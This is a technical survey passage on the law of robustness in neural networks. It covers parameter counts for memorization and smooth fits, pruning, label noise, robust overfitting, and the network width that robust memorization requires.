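Vardi and colleagues proved that deep ReLU networks can memorize n separated points with only about √n parameters. This appears at first to conflict with a law that requires about n parameters for any fit and nd for a smooth one.

Their network has a constant width of 12. It first projects the inputs onto a line and stretches the line until any two training points are at least 2 apart, so that the whole-number part of each point's position identifies it. It then divides the points, in order, into about √(n·log n) blocks. For each block, one weight contains the positions of its points, written one after another in binary, and another contains their labels. Finally, the network reads out the positions digit by digit until it finds the one that matches the input, and outputs the corresponding label.

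For n = 10,000 points at least 1 apart in the unit ball in 100 dimensions, this makes about 300 blocks of 33 points. Each position takes 35 binary digits, so a weight that stores the positions in one block needs more than 1,100 digits, compared with 32 for an ordinary parameter.

The saving in parameters comes entirely from using more bits per weight. If each of p parameters has b bits, the network can represent at most about 2^(pb) functions, ignoring a logarithmic correction for how its neurons are connected. Memorizing n arbitrary binary labels requires at least 2ⁿ functions, so pb has to be at least about n. Vardi and colleagues prove that, for any b up to about √n, a network with b-bit weights can memorize n points with about n/b parameters, which matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. Converting the large weights into extra layers would remove the saving, because it would multiply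 a depth of about √n by roughly another √n, and the network would again have about n parameters.

The law of robustness gives a lower bound on the same quantity, pb, which must be at least of order nd/L² to fit coin-toss labels with Lipschitz constant L. A network with √n weights of √n bits has pb ≈ n, so L must be at least of order √d, up to logarithmic factors. For random points on the sphere, the network's actual Lipschitz constant is much larger, of order n√d or more, because its first stage projects the inputs onto a line, as the network with 2n + d parameters does. The construction also needs subnetworks with very large Lipschitz constants to read out the digits, as *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* points out for a similar technique.

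The count of bits alone would allow a deep network to fit the data smoothly with about √(nd) weights of √(nd) bits each, far fewer than nd parameters. The number of weights can't go much lower if the network must be able to fit arbitrary labels robustly on every well-separated set of inputs. Bubeck and Sellke cite a 2019 theorem by Gao and colleagues that the VC dimension of such a model class is at least of order nd. (The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce every labelling.) For ReLU networks with p parameters, the VC dimension is at most of order p², even with unlimited precision, so p must be at least of order √(nd). With 50,000 inputs in 3,072 dimensions, √(nd) is about 12,000, compared with nd = 154 million.

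Shallower networks save fewer parameters. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, construct memorizing networks of various widths and depths. If the distances between the n points are no smaller than a fixed power of 1/n, a width times depth of about √n is enough, up to logarithms. The number of parameters is about width squared times depth. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for n = 10,000, a network of constant width needs about 100 layers and 100 parameters, one of width 10 needs 10 layers and 1,000 parameters, and one of width 100 needs constant depth and 10,000 parameters.

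These savings also depend on the points not being too close together. Yang and Yang cite a theorem of Siegel showing that on the order of n parameters are needed if distances between points can be exponentially small in n, even with only two possible labels. Just telling two such points apart takes about n binary digits.

Counting neurons instead of parameters can mislead in the same way. Yun and colleagues show that three-layer ReLU networks can memorize most data sets with about √n neurons. But connecting two hidden layers of √n neurons takes about n weights, so the parameter count is no lower than usual.

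### Shared weights

Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at many positions in an image. Bubeck and Sellke count a shared weight only once, and their bound depends only logarithmically on the number of places where it appears. On random data, sharing weights therefore makes a smooth fit harder for a given number of neurons.

Take a single hidden layer with 32 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, applied to images of 28 × 28 pixels. Each filter fits in 576 positions, which makes 18,432 neurons. With a separate output weight for each neuron, the network has about 19,300 parameters. A fully connected layer with as many neurons has about 14.5 million. For 10,000 random inputs with d = 784, √(nd/p) is about 20 for the convolutional network and 0.7 for the fully connected one. The law leaves room for the fully connected network to fit the data smoothly, but not for the convolutional one. (Real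 images are far from random in this sense, and convolution exploits the way they differ.)

Shmalo's theorem also covers convolutional layers, but it counts kink hyperplanes, and there can be one for each filter at each position. In the example, that gives a rate of √(10,000/18,433), or about 0.7 again, even though the filters share their weights. The other theorem's bound does take advantage of the sharing, but it requires a limit on the weights, which Shmalo's doesn't.

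### Sparse and distilled networks

Many trained networks still work after someone sets most of their weights to zero. If at most s of the p weights are nonzero, Bubeck and Sellke can replace p·log(1 + 60WJ/ε) in their theorem by

s·log(p·(1 + 60WJ/ε)).

This holds even if training chooses which s of the p weights to keep. There are at most pˢ ways to choose them, so the choice adds at most s·log p to the logarithm of the number of functions. A sparse network therefore needs about nd nonzero weights for a smooth fit, up to a factor logarithmic in the size of the original network.

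Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, does not get around the law either. The theorem applies to every function the small network can compute, however it is trained. If the small network's architecture is fixed in advance, the size of the large one does not matter. If the small network is a part of the large one, chosen after training, the sparse version of the theorem applies. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that distillation could help substantially only if the original network were exponentially large. In practice, though, distillation could still give the small network a smoother fit than ordinary training would.

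### Pruning and information in the mask

The sparse bound allows for a choice of weights that depends on the data as much as possible. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) refines the bound by measuring how much the choice actually depends on the data. A puzzle about pruning, the removal of weights from a network, motivated the paper.

In 2018, Frankle and Carbin found that large networks contain small subnetworks that can reach the same accuracy when trained on their own, starting near their initial weights. They called these subnetworks lottery tickets. The method for finding them, iterative magnitude pruning, trains the full network, removes the smallest weights, resets the rest to earlier values and repeats. Finding the subnetwork before training would take much less computation, but several methods designed for this, including SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, barely do better than removing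 weights at random, according to a 2020 comparison that Kumar and colleagues cite.

A mask is a list of p zeros and ones that records which weights remain. Kumar and colleagues define an effective parameter count

p_eff = I(mask; data) + E[number of remaining weights] · log₂(1 + 60WJ/ε).

The first term is the mutual information between the mask and the training data, the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. It is zero for a mask chosen without looking at the data, and it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible masks. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a pruned network that fits the data ε below the noise level has

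L ≥ (c′ε/√c) · √( ndδ / (p_eff + (δ/2)·log(4/δ)) ),

where c is the isoperimetry constant and c′ is an absolute constant.

The proof follows that of the general theorem up to the point where the chosen function has to correlate with the noise. There, Bubeck and Sellke take a union bound over all functions. If the algorithm chose its function independently of the data, no union bound would be necessary, however large the family. A lemma of Xu and Raginsky covers the cases in between by bounding the correlation in terms of mutual information. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because the factor δ makes the bound for 99% confidence ten times lower than the same expression without it.

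Kumar and colleagues argue that this is why lottery tickets exist but are hard to find early. A mask that results from repeated training contains a lot of information about the data, which gives the subnetwork a high effective parameter count, whereas a mask chosen at initialization contains little and leaves the subnetwork as limited as any small network. Searching all possible masks for the one that fits best would not get around the bound, because the chosen mask would also contain a lot of information about the data.

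The size of the effect is less convincing. If pruning keeps 5% of the weights, the mask contributes at most about 5.7 bits per remaining weight. Each of those weights already counts for log₂(1 + 60WJ/ε) bits, which is at least 5.9 when W and J are at least 1. So the mask can at most roughly double p_eff, which lowers the bound on L by a factor of about 1.4. If each weight counts for 30 bits, the mask lowers the bound by less than 10%. Keeping only 1% of the weights raises the mask's maximum contribution to 8.1 bits per remaining weight. Kumar and colleagues are right that the ratio grows without limit as networks become sparser, but it grows only logarithmically. The theorem also concerns smoothness, while the failures it is meant to explain are losses of test accuracy.

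Kumar and colleagues measured how many noisy training examples a pruned network can memorize, using Gaussian inputs with random labels, corrupted images from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a noisy version of CIFAR-10. Networks pruned by iterative magnitude pruning memorized more than networks pruned at initialization with the same number of remaining weights. In a separate task with noisy labels, the network's correlation with the noise rose during each round of training and fell after each round of pruning. The correlation vanished when they added noise to the gradients.

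These results fit the theory, but they don't measure the information in the mask, a measurement feasible only for very small networks. The pruned networks may memorize more only because training has selected weights that are easier to train further. A high effective parameter count also does not guarantee a smooth fit. As Kumar and colleagues note, an algorithm could write a copy of the data into the mask, which would raise p_eff without making the network smoother.

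The same accounting applies when someone uses the training data to choose between model classes. Picking the best of a thousand architectures adds at most about 10 bits, which is less than one 32-bit weight can hold.

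## Label noise and robust test error

The law of robustness requires noisy labels, because without noise a small model could fit the data by matching a smooth true rule. In the extreme case, a model family containing only this rule fits any number of examples with no adjustable parameters. Noise rules this out because nobody can build an annotator's mistakes into a model before they happen.

How many parameters the law requires depends on how much noise there is. The margin ε can't exceed σ², so the bound (ε/σ)·√(nd/p) is at most σ·√(nd/p), which it reaches for an exact fit. Up to constants and logarithms, an exact fit with Lipschitz constant L therefore needs

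p ≥ σ²·nd/L².

If an annotator reverses labels of ±1 with probability q, then σ² = 4q(1 − q). Reversing one label in ten gives σ² = 0.36, so the law requires about a third as many parameters as it does for coin-toss labels, where σ² = 1. Reversing one in a hundred gives about 0.04, which lowers the requirement to about a twenty-fifth of the coin-toss figure.

### Noise in carefully labelled data

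Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, defend the noise assumption with a 2021 estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are inaccurate or mislabelled. If there are two classes and the mistakes are random, σ² would be about 0.13. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, with the constants they give, would then apply only with about 4.1 million examples or more, even if the fit is exact. This figure assumes a single isoperimetric distribution and 99% confidence.

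The noise level σ² measures how much the label varies for a given input, which is different from the error rate. If every annotator mistakes a sloppy 7 for a 1, the label is wrong but has no variance. An ambiguous digit's label has variance even if no label for it counts as an error. When each image appears once, with one label, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the labels come from a noisy process or a complicated deterministic one, so measuring σ² takes several independent labels per image.

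Bubeck and Sellke tentatively propose interpreting σ² more loosely, as the "difficult" part of the learning problem. They would set it to the ordinary test error of reasonably good models, which is a couple of percent for MNIST. An MNIST model would then be below the noise level once its training error fell below that figure.

The theorem doesn't directly cover hard examples, because a hard example can have a definite label. But there is still a reason to treat hard examples as noise. Suppose a coin toss permanently fixes the label of each hard image. The label is then a function of the image, so σ² is zero. Yet if no image appears twice in the training set, the set is indistinguishable from one labeled with fresh tosses. The lower bound therefore still holds with high probability over the tosses, as long as nobody designs the model with knowledge of them. Whether hard examples act like noise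 thus depends on whether the model can predict their labels without memorizing them.

Real hard examples are somewhere in between. Better models classify some of them correctly without having seen them, so a dataset's "noise level" would drop whenever models improved. Bubeck and Sellke believe some version of the law may hold without noise, but they expect a proof to require studying how models learn, not only which functions they can represent.

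### Interpolation without noise

The noiseless results so far answer a different question, which is whether fitting the training data completely makes a model less robust on new inputs. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proves that it can for linear models.

Donhauser and colleagues study regression on Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in each coordinate, where the label is exactly θ*·x for some vector θ* of length 1. There are more dimensions than examples, so many linear functions θ·x fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the shortest θ, which is also the smoothest, since the Lipschitz constant of θ·x is ‖θ‖. They compare this fit with ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the training error and so no longer fits the data exactly. An adversary can move each new input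 by up to ρ, but only perpendicular to θ*, so that the correct label stays the same.

Let R be the ordinary test error and P the squared length of the part of θ perpendicular to θ*. The adversary can add ρ√P to the size of any error. Averaging the square over Gaussian inputs gives

robust test error = R + ρ²P + ρ·√(8PR/π).

The table applies their formulas for large n and d, with four dimensions per example and ρ = 0.4. The ridge penalty is close to the one that minimizes robust error.

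| | Exact fit | Ridge, λ = 3.5 | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant ‖θ‖ | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Perpendicular part P | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ordinary test error R | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Robust test error | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1 |

The exact fit has the lowest ordinary error but does worse under attack than a model that ignores its input. It is only half as steep as the true function, but with so few examples, much of θ points in irrelevant directions, all of which the adversary can exploit. The penalty shrinks the irrelevant part of θ faster than it damages the useful part, but the improvement is small, about 6% here.

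Donhauser and colleagues prove a similar result for classification, using adversarially trained logistic regression and an adversary who can change every coordinate by a small amount. The true class depends on a single coordinate. An exact fit has to give every training example a good margin, and they conjecture, with support from simulations, that this spreads the weights over too many coordinates. In one simulation, flipping some of the training labels made the unpenalized model more robust because the data could no longer be fitted exactly, though a well-chosen penalty still worked better. The penalty hardly helped in simulations with Euclidean perturbations, so the effect depends on how one measures distance.

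They also looked for the effect in networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart. To remove doubtful labels, they first trained networks of three widths on MNIST and discarded every image that any of them took more than 100 epochs (passes through the training data) to fit. Networks trained on 2,000 of the remaining images still had higher robust accuracy partway through training than at the end, so label noise is not the only reason a complete fit can hurt robustness. However, none of these results shows that a robust model has to be large. In the regression example, the d parameters of θ* are enough for a perfect and smooth model.

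### Stopping before the noise is fitted

The law doesn't apply to a model whose training error stays at the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at that level could therefore avoid the need for a large model. They regard the experiments in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) as confirmation.

Rice, Wong and Kolter used adversarial training on four image datasets. In this method, an attack alters each training image in repeated small steps that raise the model's loss, staying within an allowed distance of the original, and the model trains on the result. On CIFAR-10, where each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 of its range, they lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, the network's robust test error, the share of test images it misclassified under attack, was 43.2%. Robust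 training error kept falling after that, while robust test error rose to 51.4% by the end of training, a pattern they call robust overfitting.

The table gives the lowest robust test error during training and the average over the last five epochs, in percent. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

| Dataset | Limit on each pixel value: best | Final | Limit on Euclidean distance: best | Final |
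|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

The difference is as large as the progress reported for newer methods. TRADES, a training method that balances ordinary and robust error, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, about the same as plain adversarial training stopped at the right time. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor changing the size of the network prevented the overfitting. Penalties on the weights and most forms of data augmentation did no better than early stopping, although adding unlabelled images sometimes did.

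These results fit Bubeck and Sellke's suggestion but only weakly support it. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by robust error on held-out images, not by comparing the training error with a noise level. They also didn't show that early stopping lets a smaller network match a larger one. Donhauser and colleagues find robust overfitting without label noise, so seeing it on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that noise is the cause.

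More training data can make early stopping unnecessary. In experiments from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), CIFAR-10 models trained on only the original images were best at epoch 86 or 88 of 400. With 20 million extra images from a generative model, the best model came at the end of training. A plausible reason is that a network of fixed size can't memorize the peculiarities of 20 million images as it can those of 50,000.

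Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that fitting noisy labels directly increases error under adversarial attack. Their inputs are spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional unit cube, and the labels are a smooth function plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The result covers every method that fits each training label to within a fixed multiple of σ. Near a training point, such a method predicts the noisy label, so an adversary who can push a new input onto a training point adds error of order σ². If the adversary can move inputs by r, about n·r^d of the n training points are within reach. The extra error is of order n·r^d while this number is small. Once the number reaches 1, the extra error no longer shrinks toward zero, and beyond that it grows like log(n·r^d) because the adversary can pick the point with the most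 noise. Methods that may miss each label by a large enough multiple of √log n avoid this extra error.

More data makes interpolating methods less robust, because an adversary can reach a training point more easily. In one simulation with a single input variable, going from 80 to 300 examples raised the adversarial error of an interpolating method from 1.23 to 2.25. The error of a similar method that didn't interpolate fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

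Peng and Yang also trained a network to predict the fuel economy of 392 cars from their weight and horsepower, holding out 92 for testing. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its adversarial error more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. The adversarial error was lowest at epoch 20, before the ordinary error reached its minimum. Longer training did less damage when the network had seven input variables, as the theory predicts.

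Their conclusion that networks that interpolate are "fundamentally incapable of achieving robustness" goes too far for images. If 50,000 training inputs are spread evenly over a cube in 3,072 dimensions and each coordinate can change by up to 8/255, the expected number of training points within reach of a new input is below 10⁻³⁶⁰⁰. The robust error that their theorem attributes to interpolation is then practically zero. It could be larger if images lie near a low-dimensional surface, but the perturbations might still have to be large. With n = 60,000 inputs in d = 10 dimensions, for example, n·r^d reaches 1 at a perturbation size of r ≈ 0.33, which is still large.

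### Other losses

So far the training error has been a squared error, but people usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. To cover other losses, Bubeck and Sellke restate the law in terms of Rademacher complexity, the ability of a class to match random signs. For N functions with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constants of at most L, on inputs from a mixture of k isoperimetric distributions, they bound it by a constant times the larger of

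√(k/n) and L·√(c·log N/(nd)).

A standard argument turns this into a limit on overfitting. For any bounded loss that changes no faster than the prediction, the training loss and the expected loss on new data differ by at most this order, for all N functions at once (apart from a small term for the failure probability). Now let ℓ* be the lowest expected loss that any predictor can reach. A function with a training loss of ℓ* − ε has an expected loss of at least ℓ*, so the difference is at least ε. If n is large enough for the other terms to be negligible, then L must be at least of order

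ε·√(nd/(c·log N)).

This is the original law with ℓ* in place of σ², but without the improvement from ε to ε/σ. For cross-entropy with one label in ten reversed, ℓ* is about 0.33. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so the argument only works if the model's scores are capped.

According to More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, a 2025 paper by Santanu Das, Batra and Srivastava extends the law to a broad family of losses called Bregman divergences, which includes common classification losses. A convex function φ defines such a loss by

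D(y, f) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)·(y − f).

Taking φ(t) = t² gives the squared error. For labels of 0 and 1, φ(t) = t·log t + (1 − t)·log(1 − t) gives cross-entropy, with f as the predicted probability of class 1.

It's easy to see why the law should carry over to these losses. If g is the average label at an input, simple algebra gives

D(y, f) = D(y, g) + D(g, f) + (φ′(g) − φ′(f))·(y − g).

The first term averages to the noise level for this loss, and the second is never negative. A model can therefore get below the noise level only if φ′(f) correlates with the noise y − g, just as f itself must for the squared error. For cross-entropy, φ′(f) is log(f/(1 − f)), the raw score that a network computes before turning it into a probability, so the relevant Lipschitz constant is that of the score. Unlike a prediction of ±1, the score has no fixed scale, and it grows without limit as the cross-entropy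 approaches zero.

### From smooth fits to robust test error

The law relates training error to smoothness, but users of a model care about its robust error on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between the three a "fantastic open problem". More and colleagues prove one part of it for the squared error. They define the robust error at an example as the largest squared error within distance ρ of the input. If f has Lipschitz constant L, moving an input by ρ changes its output by at most Lρ, and therefore

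robust training error ≤ (√(training error) + Lρ)².

The robust test error can't be lower than the ordinary one, which is at least σ². A model with a training error of σ² − ε thus has a gap between robust test error and robust training error of at least

σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)².

This is positive as long as Lρ < σ − √(σ² − ε). The table is for the annotator who reverses one label in ten (σ² = 0.36) and perturbations of up to ρ = 0.1.

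| Training error | L | Robust training error at most | Robust test error at least | Guaranteed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.36 | none |
| 0.18 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.36 | none |

A smooth model that has memorized the noise can look almost perfectly robust on its training data, so low robust training error is not evidence of low robust test error. But the lemma doesn't show that smoothness makes a model worse on new data, because 0.36 is the noise level, which limits even the best possible predictor. With ρ = 0, the lemma reduces to ordinary overfitting, with a gap of at least ε, and smoothness only ensures that this gap persists under small perturbations.

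More and colleagues then use the gap to derive lower bounds on L for arbitrary inputs in a bounded region. For all smooth functions together, they recover the n^(1/d) bound of Wu, Huang and Zhang. For functions with a small robust loss, their bound depends on ρ, and they conclude that the order of the Lipschitz constant changes.

The n^(1/d) bound still applies to functions with a small robust loss, because it holds for every function that fits below the noise level. For a fixed ρ, the new bound never exceeds (σ − √(σ² − ε))/ρ, the point at which the guaranteed gap disappears. For an exact fit in the example, this limit is 6, however many training examples there are. The order therefore changes because the argument is weaker, not because the functions differ. The new bound also requires a number of examples exponential in d, and it doesn't involve the number of parameters.

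The inequality for the training error holds on new data as well:

robust test error ≤ (√(ordinary test error) + Lρ)².

A small Lipschitz constant limits how much an adversary can raise the test error. If the ordinary test error is 0.36, the Lipschitz constant L is 2 and the perturbation size ρ is 0.1, an adversary can raise the error to at most 0.64. But the ordinary test error can be large even without noise. For example, the cone construction can exactly fit random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere, each labeled with the sign of its first coordinate. The fit has a Lipschitz constant of about 2, and no perturbation smaller than 1/2 changes the predicted class of a training point. However, a new random point is about 1.4 away from every training point, which puts it outside all the cones. The model outputs 0 there and has a squared error of 1, no better than a model that ignores its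 input.

A low robust test error also doesn't require fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke expect a small robust test error to imply a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant. With noisy labels, the training error may not be small, since even the best predictor, the average label at each input, has a training error of about σ². If the average label varies smoothly with the input, this predictor is also robust, and the number of parameters it needs depends on how complicated the average label is, not on nd.

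## Which kind of smoothness costs parameters

The Lipschitz constant L is the steepest slope of a function anywhere. For typical inputs, the average slope may matter more, and defending a classifier mainly requires its predictions to be stable near real data. The number of parameters a fit needs depends on which of these is measured, and can differ by a factor of d.

### The average slope

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with the Poincaré inequality, an older lower bound on slopes. For Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate, it states that

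E‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ d · Var f(x).

If f correctly separates two equally common classes over the whole distribution, its variance is close to 1, so its average squared gradient is at least about d. But a function can fit the training set and be almost constant everywhere else. Its variance is then tiny, so the inequality allows the exponentially small average squared gradients that Bubeck and Sellke describe.

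A small average slope also takes few parameters. Keep only three coordinates of each input, and put a cone of height 1 and radius δ on each training point in this three-dimensional space. The model stores three coordinates and a label for each point, or 4n numbers. Each cone has slope 1/δ, but a random input lands in a given cone with probability of at most about 0.27·d^(3/2)·δ³. The average squared gradient is therefore at most about

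0.27 · n · d^(3/2) · δ.

As δ shrinks, the average squared gradient goes to zero while L = 1/δ grows without limit. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, δ = 10⁻¹² gives an average of about 0.002 with 200,000 parameters of about 50 bits each. The fit is useless against an adversary, who can remove the fitted label from the output by moving a training input by 10⁻¹².

### The total weight of a two-layer network

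The Barron norm of a function is the smallest total weight, Σⱼ |aⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖, of any two-layer network that computes it. The partial proofs of the original conjecture showed that fitting random labels takes a total weight of at least order √n. This bound doesn't depend on the number of neurons m, so a larger network can't get below it.

Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues construct a "harmonic network" by repeatedly adding small groups of neurons. It fits the data approximately, with close to the minimum of n/d neurons and close to the minimum total weight. Baum's network and another one in their paper have about as few neurons but a larger total weight. Since one network can nearly minimize both, there is no trade-off between size and the Barron norm.

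With n = 10,000 and d = 100, increasing the number of neurons from 100 to 10,000 lowers the conjectured minimum of L from 10 to 1, but the minimum total weight stays of order 100. A particular network can also have a small L and a large total weight. The network with one cap per training point has L below 7, but each of its 10,000 neurons has a weight of 10, for a total of 100,000.

### The largest pixel change

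Attacks on image classifiers often limit how much each pixel may change. The distance between two images is then the largest difference in any pixel, and L∞ denotes the Lipschitz constant for this distance. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a variant of their law also holds for this distance, and they point out that their proof works for essentially any distance that satisfies the isoperimetry condition.

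The condition is hard to satisfy with a large effective dimension because the brightness of a single pixel is a function with L∞ = 1. If the pixels vary independently between 0 and 1, this function doesn't concentrate around its mean, so the effective dimension is of order 1 and the lower bound is √(n/p) instead of √(nd/p).

For such images, the factor d is absent. Suppose we have 50,000 images with 3,072 independent, uniformly distributed pixels and coin-toss labels. Two images are at most 1 apart, so any fit has L∞ ≥ 2. For any fixed choice of 89 pixels, there is a 99% probability that every two images differ by at least 1/2 in at least one of them. Cones of radius 1/4, measured on these pixels alone, then don't overlap, and they fit the data with L∞ = 4. This fit takes 4.5 million parameters, while nd is 154 million. The number of pixels needed grows only like log n, so about n·log n parameters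 are enough.

The same difficulty can arise when pixels are dependent. If inputs from a single distribution satisfy the condition with effective dimension d_eff, every pixel varies by only about 1/√d_eff. All the training inputs are then close together in this distance, and a fit of any size has L∞ of at least order √(d_eff/log(nd)). The law's bound, √(n·d_eff/p), exceeds this only when p is below about n·log(nd), so a law of this form can't show that a model needs more parameters than that.

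Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, construct a ReLU network that fits arbitrary data with two classes with the smallest possible L∞, which is 2 divided by the smallest distance between points with opposite labels. The network finds the nearest training point and computes the value of a cone centred there. It has on the order of nd·log d nonzero weights, which gives an upper bound on the number needed.

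### Protecting a ball around each training point

A defender may not mind how steep f is between the training points, as long as no small perturbation of a training point changes its label. This is robust memorization. Let the class separation Δ be the smallest distance between two training points with different labels, and let r be the radius of the ball that f has to label correctly around each point. What matters is the ratio

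ρ = 2r/Δ,

because rescaling the data changes r and Δ together. (The letter ρ stood for the size of a perturbation in the previous section.) At ρ = 1 two balls with different labels touch, which no continuous function can accommodate. For MNIST, leaving aside the closest 5% of images, Δ is about 4.06, so balls of radius 1 have a ratio of about 0.49.

A fit with Lipschitz constant L protects balls of radius 1/L, but a function can protect the same balls with a much larger L. Yu and colleagues give a data set for which two-layer networks of a certain width can protect balls of every radius below Δ/2. But for at least one such radius r, no network of that width fits the data with L∞ ≤ 1/r.

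For random data, however, the coin-toss proof of the law also covers robust memorization. Let A be the set of inputs around which f gives the label +1 throughout a ball of radius r, and let B be the corresponding set for −1. Every point of A is at least 2r from every point of B, since otherwise the midpoint would need both labels. So the function

g(x) = dist(x, B)/r − 1, clipped to [−1, 1],

equals 1 on A and −1 on B, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r. If f robustly memorizes the data, g fits them exactly. A family of N functions f produces at most N functions g, so the coin-toss bound applies with L = 1/r and gives

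log N ≥ nd·r²/(4c),

where c is the isoperimetry constant.

With 50,000 Gaussian inputs in 3,072 dimensions and r = 1/2 (a ratio of about 0.77), a model needs about 430,000 32-bit parameters, exactly as many as a smooth fit with L = 2. By this count, letting the model be steep between the balls does not reduce the number of parameters needed. For parameters of ordinary precision, protecting random training points within a fixed radius takes on the order of nd parameters, as a smooth fit does.

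### Lower bounds that allow unlimited precision

Using weights with many digits could still reduce the number of parameters needed, as it does for ordinary memorization. The VC dimension of the model class limits this reduction, however precise the weights are.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved the lower bound of order nd on the VC dimension, from which the minimum of √(nd) parameters followed, in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Their theorem applies to any class that can robustly memorize every labelling of every set of n inputs more than 2r apart, giving the correct label everywhere within radius r of each input. Ordinary memorization needs a VC dimension of only about n·log n. Bubeck and Sellke describe this theorem as a restricted version of their law for bounded L.

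The minimum of √(nd) parameters applies when the network can have any depth. A ReLU network with H layers and p parameters has VC dimension at most of order H·p·log p, so with a fixed number of layers, p must be at least about nd, up to a logarithmic factor.

The factor d in this result requires balls that almost touch. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, work out how the factor depends on the ratio ρ. Take k of the coordinate vectors, e₁, …, e_k, and give each an arbitrary label sⱼ = ±1. Let a = Σⱼ sⱼeⱼ, and let the training set be a with label +1 and −a with label −1. Half the distance between these two points is √k. Each eⱼ is at distance √(k − 1) from the training point with the same label. A continuous function that protects the two training points with a ratio of at least √(1 − 1/k) therefore also labels all k coordinate vectors correctly.

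Placing n/2 copies of the pair far apart gives nk/2 points that the class can label in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least nk/2. The largest k that a given ratio allows is about 1/(1 − ρ²), up to a maximum of d. This is 1 at ρ = 0.5 and 5 at ρ = 0.9, and it doesn't reach d = 3,072 until ρ is about 0.9998. At moderate ratios, this argument therefore shows only that the VC dimension is at least of order n. The evidence for a factor of d comes from the count of functions for random data.

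### Networks that protect every ball

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to protect any n points in the unit ball with a ratio below 1/2, when the class separation is fixed. Yu and colleagues remove both the logarithmic factors and the limit on the ratio, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel.

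Their network works with one box per training image. Let the classes be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For image i, with label yᵢ, the network computes

Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ · (1 − Sᵢ(x)/(Δ − 2r)),

where Sᵢ(x) adds up how far each pixel of x lies beyond the allowed change r from image i. Inside the box around image i, nothing lies beyond it and Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ. Inside the box of an image from another class, at least one pixel exceeds the limit by Δ − 2r or more, so Eᵢ(x) ≤ 0. The largest of all the Eᵢ is therefore the correct label in every box.

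The network processes one training image every two layers, passing forward the input and the largest value found so far. It has 2n + 1 layers of at most 3d + 1 neurons and (n − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 nonzero weights. For CIFAR-10's dimensions, that is about 1.84 billion nonzero weights, or 12 times nd. As the balls approach each other, Δ − 2r goes to zero and the weights grow in magnitude without limit, so the network can be extremely steep between the boxes.

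Most entries of its weight matrices are zero, because copying d numbers to the next layer uses a d × d matrix with only d nonzero entries. Kim and colleagues count every entry, which turns nd into nd², or about 8.5 trillion in the CIFAR-10 example. That count is appropriate for measuring the memory that ordinary dense layers occupy. The nonzero count is the right one to compare with the law of robustness, because the positions of the zeros are fixed in advance and only the other weights can be adjusted.

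Yu and colleagues can construct their large network in polynomial time. But they also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer network with two hidden neurons can robustly memorize a given data set.

### How wide the network must be

Depth can't make up for a first layer that is too narrow. To prove this, Kim and colleagues use a data set in which the origin has one label and the d coordinate vectors e₁, …, e_d have the other. The separation is 1, so each ball has radius ρ/2. A first layer with m neurons and weight matrix W passes on only the m numbers in Wx, so moving an input x along a direction that W maps to zero doesn't change the output.

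These directions form a subspace of at least d − m dimensions. The squared distances from the d coordinate vectors to this subspace add up to at most m, so some eⱼ is within √(m/d) of it. If that distance is less than ρ, the ball around eⱼ and the ball around the origin contain two points with the same Wx, and the network gives both the same label. Therefore

m ≥ ρ²·d.

For general n, the first layer needs at least ρ²·min(n − 1, d) neurons. With d = 3,072 and more than d training points, a ratio of ρ = 1/2 requires at least 768 neurons.

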